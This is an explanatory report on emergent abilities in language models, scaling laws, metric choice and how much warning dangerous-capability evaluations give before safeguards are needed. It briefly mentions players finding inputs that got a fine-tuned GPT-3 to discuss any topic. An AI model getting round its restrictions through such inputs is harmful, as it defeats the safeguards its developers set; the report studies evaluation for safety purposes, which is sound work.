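# Emergent Abilities, Smooth Metrics and the Lead Time of AI Capability Evaluations

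## What scaling curves measure and why lead time matters

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. People can use it to answer questions or write software. For years developers improved these models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text. Some abilities seemed to appear abruptly. A series of small models failed a test completely, and then a larger one passed it. Researchers called these emergent abilities, and since 2023 they have disagreed about whether the jumps come from the models or from how the tests are scored.

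The disagreement matters most to people who have to act before the next model exists. Suppose a developer tests a new model for the ability to guide an amateur through building a biological weapon and does not find it. The developer then releases the model and starts training a larger one. Strictly, the finding covers only the tested model and the few ways the testers prompted it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, points out in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that tests can generally show that a capability is present but cannot show that it is absent. But no developer tests continuously, so every developer relies on an old negative result for some time.

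Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Google calls them "critical capability levels". The framework also sets lower "alert thresholds", meant to identify a model whose successors may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Whether an alert comes early enough depends on how the ability grows between tests, and most of what researchers know about that growth comes from scaling curves.

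### Tokens, loss and training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model processes a passage and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss on that prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. Pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average of these losses over a large sample of text, and lower is better.

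Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, Kaplan and colleagues calculate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens. The factor is six because, for each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and two trillion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations.

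A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or sometimes a test score, to model size, data or compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

Here C is compute (or size, or data), L∞ is a floor that no amount of scaling removes, and α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues, which introduced the model Chinchilla, uses a formula with one term that shrinks with more parameters, another that shrinks with more tokens, and a floor that should equal the entropy of natural text.

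The exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve without a floor and put the compute exponent at about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or 0.89. A loss of 2.0 would fall to 1.78, and the geometric mean probability the model assigns to the correct token would rise from about 13.5 percent to about 17 percent. The next tenfold increase would cut the remaining loss by another 11 percent. This relationship is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which is why loss looks so orderly and why developers trust it when they plan a training run.

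That trust has limits because a scaling law only summarizes completed runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model, since slopes can differ between experimental regimes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts loss less well as the compute gap between the fitted runs and the target run widens. Even so, loss is easier to forecast than capabilities.

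### From loss to a test score

People worry about a model's performance on downstream tasks rather than its loss itself. These tasks test something a model can do, such as adding three-digit numbers or finding a flaw in a piece of software. Each task needs a metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Under exact match, an answer earns a point only if all of it agrees with the reference answer, so a sum with one wrong digit earns nothing. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability a model gave to an answer and the outcome, so it normally improves when a model's confidence in the right answer rises from 10 to 30 percent, even if the model would still have picked a wrong one.

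A scaling curve plots performance against scale. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) started most of the argument about emergence with the curves in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which show one finished model per point and use training compute as the measure of scale. They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They also warned that no single number captures scale. Chinchilla, for example, used about as much training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but has a quarter of the parameters, so the two are close together on a compute axis and far apart on a parameter axis.

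A score may not follow the loss, partly because the loss averages over all tokens. If one token in a million belongs to text about some specialized laboratory procedure, a model could go from very poor to perfect predictions of those tokens and lower its average loss by only a few millionths, too little to see on the loss curve. Scores also have floors. Guessing on a four-option exam earns 25 percent, and a model can improve a good deal before it beats guessing. Every test also has a resolution, the smallest success rate it can detect, which depends on the number of questions and attempts. With fifty questions and one attempt at each, the lowest score above zero is 2 percent, so a model with a true success rate of half a percent will usually score zero.

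### Lead time and response time

Storm and flood forecasters faced the problem of timing warnings long before AI developers did. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) describes schemes in which the warning level can depend on the time left before a hazard begins. A storm may justify a higher warning level tomorrow than today, even if its expected severity and certainty stay the same, and it justifies no warning when it is too far in the future.

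Lead time is the time between the first usable warning of an AI ability and the ability's arrival. Response time is the time people need to put safeguards in place after the warning. A warning is useful only if the lead time exceeds the response time. With ten months of warning, a developer who needs six months to secure its systems will finish four months before the ability arrives, but a developer who needs fourteen will be exposed for four months.

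The word "usable" matters here because testing also takes time. CSET notes that almost a year passed after OpenAI released GPT-4 before researchers had developed and run trials of its usefulness for planning biological attacks. If the warning had come from trials like those, the lead time would have started almost a year after the model's release.

Response time is easy to underestimate. It includes deciding who does what as well as technical work, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft and building filters against misuse. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction counts preparedness to respond as one of the four components of a warning system, and notes in *Early warning system* that failure in one component can bring down the whole system. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues similarly that governments need to settle who will act,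 and with what authority and resources, well before a model crosses a threshold. Under Google's framework, the company may wait until a model reaches the critical level to choose specific mitigations, because it cannot always tell in advance which ones will suit. This is understandable, but any safeguard that takes months to build will then not be ready until months after the model reaches that level.

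Developers try to give themselves time to respond by setting a safety margin, the gap between the test score that triggers action and the score they think dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes margins measured in months or in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. The company's first framework, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, aimed to repeat its tests for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explanation of what the company's safety margin is or what determines how often it tests.

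A very wide margin has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may impose ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. A developer that issues a warning at every faint sign will sometimes delay a harmless model, and after a few false alarms its own staff may start to ignore the warnings.

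### Sharpness, predictability and calendar speed

People arguing about emergence often conflate how steep a curve is, whether anyone can predict where it will turn upward, and how many months the rise takes. These can vary separately, and only some combinations are dangerous.

A scaling curve is sharp if the score rises from near chance to high within a small increase in scale, so that few or no models score in between. Sharpness depends on the metric and on the horizontal axis. For example, a curve that rises abruptly under exact match may rise gradually under a metric that gives partial credit.

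A change can be sudden and still predictable, because predictability depends on what forecasters know. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. If developers knew that an ability would appear at 10²⁹ operations, far beyond today's largest training runs, they would have years to prepare however sudden the jump. CSET observes that the formal definition of emergence given by Wei and colleagues mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although their paper relies on both. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise finds two separate ideas in their account, unpredictability and the size of the jump. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), treats the location of the turning point as a separate problem. Even if performance will take off somewhere, he writes, "we don't know how to predict in advance where".

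Capabilities are hardest to forecast before models begin to beat chance, which is also when warning would be most valuable. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes forecasts made before this point from those made after it. Once models beat chance, forecasters can extend a trend, and their predictions can be very accurate. Until then, they have no trend to extend because all the scores look like guessing.

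The warning a scaling curve gives in calendar time depends partly on how fast developers increase training compute, the curve's horizontal axis. The November 2026 update of *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months and grows tenfold in about 17 months. If compute only doubled each year, tenfold growth would take more than three years, and the same curves would give more than twice as much warning.

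Smooth progress can be fast, though people often hear "smooth" as "slow". Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complains about this in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. "Takeoff" there means the transition to AI far more capable than today's. A smooth takeoff might well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because useful AI systems would be speeding up AI development throughout. That is a weakly held guess about the whole field, but the distinction between "smooth" and "slow" applies just as well to a single test.

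### A smooth curve with no warning in it

A smooth scaling curve guarantees little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a model's odds of success on some dangerous task (successes divided by failures) equal (C/10²⁶)², where C is its training compute. Every doubling of compute then multiplies the odds by four, and the success rate plotted against the logarithm of compute is a smooth S-shaped curve. Suppose also that a 50 percent success rate is the dangerous level and that the test has fifty questions.

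| Training compute (FLOP) | True success rate | Expected passes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁵ | 1% | 0.5 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 4% | 2 |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 14% | 7 |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 39% | 20 |
| 1 × 10²⁶ | 50% | 25 |
| 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 72% | 36 |

One developer releases a model at 10²⁵ in compute and the next at 10²⁶. The earlier model has about a 60 percent chance of failing all fifty questions. If it does, the developer records the ability as absent and has no reason to start preparing before the next model, which comes about 17 months later at Epoch AI's rate of growth. The first warning then comes from a model already at the dangerous level, so the lead time is zero.

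Another developer starts at the same place but releases a model at every doubling. Its third model passes about seven questions, which is hard to overlook. Its first model above the dangerous level comes two doublings later, so this developer has about ten months of lead time. The ability follows the same curve in both cases, so the difference in lead time comes entirely from the spacing of the models.

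On a longer test of 500 questions, the first developer's early model would probably have passed about five, a score of 1 percent. To interpret that score, the developer needs to know the shape of the curve as well as its own position on it. On this curve, a score of 1 percent means that the next model is dangerous. If the curve were shallower, so that ten times the compute only tripled the odds, the next model would score about 3 percent.

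A precursor is a quantity that can be measured before a model crosses a threshold and indicates that the crossing is near. The 1 percent score could be a precursor only for a developer who already knew the curve. Loss might be one if performance on a given task reliably begins to improve at a given loss. Other possible precursors are a partial-credit score and the performance of a weaker model after extra training on the task.

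Researchers have looked for precursors in different ways, and some of the results are more relevant to lead time than others. A published scaling curve compares models that have already been trained, often with wide gaps in compute between them. Rescoring the same outputs with a different metric can reveal hidden progress, but it leaves open whether anyone would have chosen the right metric in advance. Researchers who control the training can save a model at many points during a run, or train the same small model repeatedly from different random starts. This gives them the closely spaced measurements that released models lack, though usually on harmless tasks. Forecasting the results of an unseen model is a harder test than fitting known results. The biological and cyber assessments come closest to the abilities people worry about, but they cover few models, and developers may have changed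 the training method and tools as well as the compute between generations.

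## Reports of abilities that appear abruptly with scale

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers tested every size on arithmetic, using 2,000 random problems of each type and counting only answers that were exactly right. They put solved examples in the prompt before each problem, a method called few-shot prompting, which does not change the model's parameters.

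On three-digit addition, no version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got even 1 percent right. The version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the largest got 80 percent. Memorization explains little of this, because the researchers found only 17 of the 2,000 problems in the training data. The largest version also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

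Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, used this result to illustrate what they called a paradoxical combination, in which developers could closely predict a larger model's loss but not its specific abilities. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than single days. This complicates safety because the predictable loss gives developers the confidence to pay for a larger model before they know what it will be able to do.

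The other examples vary in strength. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25 percent. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, while the version with 280 billion scored 60 percent. In another example, a Google model that writes computer programs doubled in size from 68 to 138 billion parameters, and the share of its programs that solved the problem rose from 6 to 13 percent. That is a fast rise, but testing the smaller model would already have revealed the ability.

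Ganguli and colleagues also describe surprises that do not depend on an abrupt jump in ability. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. In a case like this, the warning comes late because nobody tried the right input, regardless of the scaling curve's shape.

### Where the definition came from

The physicist Philip Anderson argued in a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", that changes in quantity can produce unexpected changes in kind. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied the idea to AI in January 2022, in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change caused by an increase in scale, and reserved "phase transition" for sharp changes. One of his examples of a sharp change was uranium, which can sustain a chain reaction only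 above a certain mass. He described specialization as more continuous.

Later that year, Wei and colleagues adapted Steinhardt's definition to language models. They added that performance stays near chance up to a critical scale and then rises well above chance, which they called a phase transition. This dropped Steinhardt's distinction between emergence and sharp change, and much of the later debate is about the sharpness they added.

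*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses a stricter definition of emergence, based on scientific usage. It requires at least that a system has reorganized so that a simpler description can predict its behavior without the microscopic details. A jump in a test score does not establish this. The question mostly doesn't matter to people worried about misuse, because the harm depends on what a model can do. An internal mechanism would matter to them if researchers could see it forming before the score rose. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, most of the reported abilities have not been tested for such a mechanism.

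### The catalogue of 2022

Wei and colleagues drew their cases from earlier work by others. Many came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. One of its tasks mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score on this task stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then rose. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, rose at about 10²³ FLOP.

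The GPT-3 figure is for the 13-billion-parameter version, which scored 8 percent on OpenAI's own three-digit addition test. It therefore marks the point where the score starts to rise. Most of the gain on OpenAI's test came with the next model, which used nearly 14 times the compute. The 29-billion-parameter version of LaMDA used almost exactly as much compute as this GPT-3 version but still scored near zero on the BIG-Bench task, so compute alone evidently does not determine the point at which an ability appears.

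On MMLU, versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing. The largest versions, trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ operations, did much better.

Some of the reported abilities are techniques that only start to help at a certain model size. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user has the model write out intermediate steps before its final answer. With LaMDA on mathematical word problems, this beat ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning a model on written instructions made it worse at 7 × 10²¹ operations or fewer and better at about 10²³. Testers might therefore try a technique on a small model, find it useless and leave it out when they test the large one. These thresholds did not last long, though. Soon after the instruction result, another group got similar behavior from a model with 11 billion parameters and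 a different architecture.

To see how common jumps were, two of the catalogue's authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They judged 67, about a third, to be emergent and 58 to improve smoothly. On another 45, no model beat chance, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, some because they had too few questions. Arithmetic and mathematics had fewer jumps than the authors expected. They found no clear trend in which types of task jumped, so a tester could not have used the type of task to predict where the next jump would come.

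The sorting also involved judgment. BIG-Bench had its own measures, "linearity" for steady improvement and "breakthroughness" for sudden jumps. The survey cites the task of identifying periodic elements as having high breakthroughness, but Wei and colleagues put it among the smooth ones. In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei later added to the 67 tasks 51 subjects from a single exam, MMLU, each counted separately, and 19 other abilities and techniques.

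### The Word in Context case

The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Random guessing scores 50 percent on average. The largest GPT-3 model scored 49.4 percent with 32 solved examples in the prompt, and OpenAI's researchers tried several phrasings without finding one that worked well.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* offered a possible reason. GPT-3 processes text from left to right and learns by predicting the next token. Other models of the time were bidirectional, using the words on both sides of a given word, or learned by "denoising", which means restoring deliberately corrupted text. The paper suggested that such designs might help with tasks that involve comparing two passages, and it called a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size a promising direction. This was a reasonable guess, since a much smaller bidirectional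 model, BERT-Large, had reached 69.6 percent after fine-tuning on the task.

Chinchilla also failed, at about 5 × 10²³ operations and with one example in the prompt. Google then trained PaLM, another left-to-right model, in three sizes. Wei and colleagues report a significant jump between the 62-billion-parameter version, which used about as much compute as GPT-3, and the 540-billion-parameter version, which used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens and made none of the large architectural changes that OpenAI's researchers had proposed, so more scale was enough to produce the jump.

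The case shows the risk of explaining a failure too quickly. A developer who accepted the architectural explanation in 2020 would have expected larger models of the same kind to keep failing, and would have been wrong within two years. That developer would have seen no reason to prepare for the ability, even if it had been dangerous.

It is less clear that the ability arrived suddenly. Wei and colleagues did not plot a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA whose training compute falls between Chinchilla's and PaLM's. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes this left-to-right model, which has 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. Training took about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, a third of PaLM's compute. The model scored 51.25 percent with one example in the prompt and 58.46 percent with several. The second score may mean that the rise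 had already begun, but it calls for some caution because GPT-3 had scored about 55 percent with several examples on the development set, and that small lead over chance disappeared on the official test.

The prompt clearly mattered too. With no examples, GPT-3 scored 0 percent on this two-way choice, where random guessing would score about 50 percent, so the way the question was set up must have caused the low score. BERT-Large could already do the task after fine-tuning, so the new ability that appeared with PaLM was doing it from a prompt.

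### The gaps between the models

Wei and colleagues list each model's training compute, so the gaps between the points on their curves can be calculated. The table gives the increase in compute from the second-largest model in each family to the largest. The last column shows how long a developer would take to make that increase if its compute grew fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for frontier models.

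| Family | Models listed | Increase in compute at the last step | Time at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | 14 times | 19 months |
| LaMDA | 13 | 4.6 times | 11 months |
| Gopher | 4 | 43 times | 28 months |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 66 times | 31 months |
| PaLM | 3 | 8.7 times | 16 months |

The Gopher family has no model between 7 billion parameters, where its MMLU score was near chance, and 280 billion, where it scored 60 percent. Either a sudden jump or a steady climb lasting more than two years could explain those two scores. Chinchilla has the same problem on a larger scale. Of the 137 abilities on Wei's list, 44 are in MMLU subjects and first appeared in the largest Chinchilla model, so about a third of the list depends on one 66-fold step between two models.

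LaMDA gives better evidence of an abrupt change because it has more models, with smaller steps in scale between them. Its arithmetic score rose from near zero to well above zero within a fivefold increase in compute, about a year's growth. But the larger of the two models had also trained on more than twice as many tokens, so the comparison mixes the effects of model size and data.

Each point also usually comes from a single training run. If the same recipe sometimes produces a model that can do a task and sometimes one that cannot, a curve with one run per size may show a jump whose location depends partly on chance. Later experiments with small models have examined how much this matters.

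These curves are good evidence that a larger model can succeed at a task where a smaller one built in much the same way scores at chance. They cannot show where between the two sizes the rise began or how steep it was. They also don't test anyone's ability to forecast, because Wei and colleagues assembled them after the results were known.

A compute threshold based on one model family may also be too high for the next. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, although PaLM had used slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. They suggest that the difference came from better training data, with more code and more languages, and from changes such as splitting numbers into separate digits. Nobody had tested these explanations one at a time, because of the cost. A developer that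 had planned its safeguards around the older models' compute would have reached these abilities before the safeguards were in place.

### What the scores were hiding

Wei and colleagues knew that the scoring might be responsible for some of the jumps, since exact match can hide small improvements until whole answers start to come out correct. They did not think this explained everything, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, and on three tasks with written answers the jump remained under metrics that give partial credit. From 2023, critics argued much more forcefully that the choice of metric was responsible for the jumps.

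"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also reports cross-entropy loss on the answers to six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's score had jumped. On all six, the loss fell as the models grew, even while the score was still close to random, so the smaller models were making progress that the score did not show.

The details make this fall in loss less promising as an early warning for developers. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models give fewer extreme probabilities, so fewer answers of either kind get a probability near zero. The losses on right and wrong answers separated only at a certain scale, which was when the scores rose. Until then, a falling loss could mean only that a model had become less extreme in its guesses. Wei and colleagues concluded that the analysis gave no straightforward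 way to predict when an ability would emerge.

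## Rescoring the same model outputs with smoother metrics

The best-known criticism of the reported jumps is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford. They rescored answers that models had already given. Where exact match produced a jump, a metric with partial credit produced steady improvement. They concluded that a researcher's choice of metric can create an apparent emergent ability without any sudden change in the models.

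### From loss to exact match

The argument starts with a scaling law. Suppose a model's loss per token falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. Since loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the correct token is

p = exp(−loss)

Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact match, so every token has to be right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is

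exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance is more forgiving. It is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one, so lower is better. Ignoring additions and deletions, its expected value is

token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

The edit distance falls linearly as p rises. Exact match barely rises while p is low, then climbs quickly. The table shows both for a five-token answer.

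| Chance of a correct token (p) | Loss per token | Token edit distance | Exact match | Expected passes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 3.75 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 95 |

The model in the first row gets a quarter of its tokens right, but it has about a 91 percent chance of failing all 100 questions and scoring zero. A tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

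Besides a metric that distorts the error rate, Schaeffer and colleagues name two conditions that help produce an apparent jump: too few questions to measure the small models' scores, and too few large models to fill in the upper part of the curve.

If exact match equals p^L, its negative logarithm equals L times the loss. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 percent between its two largest versions, so its loss on the answer tokens must have fallen by about 91 percent. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, general pretraining loss would fall by only about 12 percent over the same increase in compute. To use the formula, a forecaster therefore needs the loss on the particular task, which may fall much faster than the general loss.

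### Arithmetic with the outputs held fixed

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on GPT-3 and its InstructGPT variants, because the public could query them. They asked four sizes of model to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, the scores jumped when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the models improved steadily with size. Only the metric differed, so this is good evidence that it affected the shape of the curve.

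They then kept exact match but generated more test problems, and even the smallest model scored above chance on both tasks. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

The larger test matters more for early warning than the new metric because it found traces of the ability in models that had seemed to lack it, using the score people originally cared about. But arithmetic problems take very little effort to write and grade. CSET describes a trial by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in which groups spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. Running 3,000 such trials would be hard. Sampling many answers to each question can also improve resolution, if the answers are easy to grade.

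The four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last step is a 26-fold increase with no model in between, so performance could have changed fairly abruptly within it under either metric, even if the four scores appear to improve smoothly.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* raises several other objections. It argues that the supposedly smooth curves have irregularities and notes that the comparison with the mathematical model is only qualitative. It also criticizes the logarithmic vertical axis on the graph from the larger test, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look modest. This last objection is fair if the claim is that the jump has gone away, but it has less force against the claim that a steady fall in errors causes the jump, because p^L rises steeply too.

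Another objection in the survey is that edit distance may not measure arithmetic at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is only one edit away but wrong by 7,000. This may not matter much for forecasting. A useful precursor has to change steadily and have a known relationship to the score being forecast, and a metric can do both even if it is a poor way to grade sums.

### Which metrics produce the jumps

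PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues could not query them and instead looked at where the reported jumps occurred in BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if the models themselves were changing abruptly, the jumps should appear under all reasonable metrics.

To find possible cases of emergence, the researchers used BIG-Bench's emergence score, which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the median change from one model size to the next. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. A high score only suggests a jump, so the researchers also checked the list that Wei had compiled by hand. On that list, jumps appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92 percent of them. Multiple-choice grade awards a point if the model gives the correct option the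 highest probability and nothing otherwise.

According to the survey, the analysis counted a case as emergent only if its score exceeded 100, a demanding cutoff. A family of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would have an emergence score of just 8.5. The survey suggests considering scores between 20 and 100, but its own example would still fall below that range. The result from Wei's list does not depend on any cutoff.

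The 92 percent figure has a different weakness. It needs to be compared with the share of smoothly improving tasks that are scored with the same two metrics. If that share is also high, most of the jumps would occur under those metrics even if the metrics did not cause them.

Some jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper gives about a million). Among that many curves, some will look odd by chance.

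### Multiple-choice questions and the Brier score

The p^L formula cannot explain a jump on a multiple-choice test where the model makes a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute those jumps to the all-or-nothing grading of each question. Suppose a question has two options and a model's probability for the right one rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and then to 0.55. The multiple-choice grade is 0, 0 and then 1. The Brier score falls from 0.49 (the square of 1 − 0.30) to 0.30 and then to 0.20, so it reflects the first improvement, when the grade stays at 0.

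This explains a jump on one question more easily than a jump on a whole exam. If different questions cross the halfway point at different model sizes, the exam score will rise gradually even though each grade is all-or-nothing. The score will rise sharply only if many questions cross at about the same size.

The researchers tested the idea on LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. They chose tasks on which its multiple-choice grade had jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the outputs with the Brier score. According to the survey, there were only three such tasks, and one of them had not shown a jump under the original metric either. The remaining two are weak support for a general claim about multiple-choice tests.

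### Jumps made on purpose

In the last set of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create sudden jumps in ability in image models, where they knew of no reports of such jumps. They trained small networks called autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. Larger networks reconstructed images with steadily smaller errors. They then scored the networks by the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as the networks got larger.

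The researchers got a similar result by grouping questions. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, classified handwritten characters with steadily rising accuracy as they got larger. When a network earned credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly, scores jumped as the networks grew. In AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda compares this to an intervention, because the researchers changed one variable and observed the effect.

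The vision tests show that a harsh metric is enough to produce a jump, but they do not establish that harsh metrics produced the jumps in Gopher or PaLM, which could have had a different cause.

### The optimistic conclusion

Some people took the result as reassurance about dangerous abilities. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, concludes that nobody needs to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities). It quotes Schaeffer as saying, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The computer scientist Andrew Ng drew a similar lesson in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. He expects harmful uses to develop gradually, leaving "plenty of time to spot issues in advance" as long as people keep testing and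 monitoring their systems. According to CSET, the US House science committee wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had debunked the work of Wei and colleagues.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claim only that some previously reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, which look abrupt because of the metric. They allow that other abilities may really appear abruptly.

The optimistic conclusion also assumes that somebody will know which smooth metric to follow before the dangerous model exists, and that gradual improvement will be slow enough to allow a response. In the five-token example, exact match rises from 3 to 59 percent when p rises only from 0.5 to 0.9, and a developer could make that improvement between one release and the next. Ng's argument therefore depends heavily on his condition about continued testing.

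### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that a mistake on one token does not change the chance of a mistake on another. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is untrue, but defend the assumption as an approximation that matches the general shape of the curves.

The assumption that errors are independent matters a lot when forecasting from a smooth score, because the same average edit distance can go with very different shares of perfect answers. Suppose a model gets half its tokens right on five-token answers, for an average edit distance of 2.5. If its errors are independent, about 3 percent of its answers will be perfect. If each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, half will be perfect. If every answer contains two or three errors, none will be.

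Clustered errors also weaken the explanation of the jumps. If the tokens in an answer are always all right or all wrong together, exact match equals the single-token accuracy p, so it rises no more sharply than p does.

Independence seems to be a fair approximation for short sums, since exact match did fall roughly geometrically with length, but it works much less well for long answers. At 99 percent accuracy per token, the formula gives a 1,000-token answer about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being perfect. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small fraction of "key tokens" accounts for most of the risk, and that their number grows more slowly than the length of the text. If so, accuracy declines with length much more slowly than p^L. Models can also correct an earlier mistake later in the same answer, but exact match on a fixed string gives no credit for this. *A model of errors in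 transformers* (2026) also treats p^L as the naive result of assuming independent errors, and models accuracy without that assumption.

A forecaster would therefore need to know both how common errors are and how they cluster. The clustering might change with scale, for example if larger models are better at detecting their own mistakes.

### What partial credit leaves unexplained

All-or-nothing grading of each question partly explains the jumps that Wei and colleagues found on multiple-choice tasks. For written answers, they used partial-credit metrics including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words or phrases in an answer with those in a reference.

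Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE are themselves sharp metrics. BLEU depends on matching sequences of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, a small rise in the error rate made both scores fall steeply. This is a good answer for BLEU and ROUGE, but Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points to a task of converting text from a phonetic alphabet, where even the cross-entropy loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Loss is continuous, so the choice between exact match and partial credit cannot account for the kink.

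A year after the original paper, its lead author published a result that weakens the case for the Brier score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines how predictability changes as a tester turns probabilities into a multiple-choice score. The researchers used five model families with many checkpoints and measured how closely each question's score tracked training compute.

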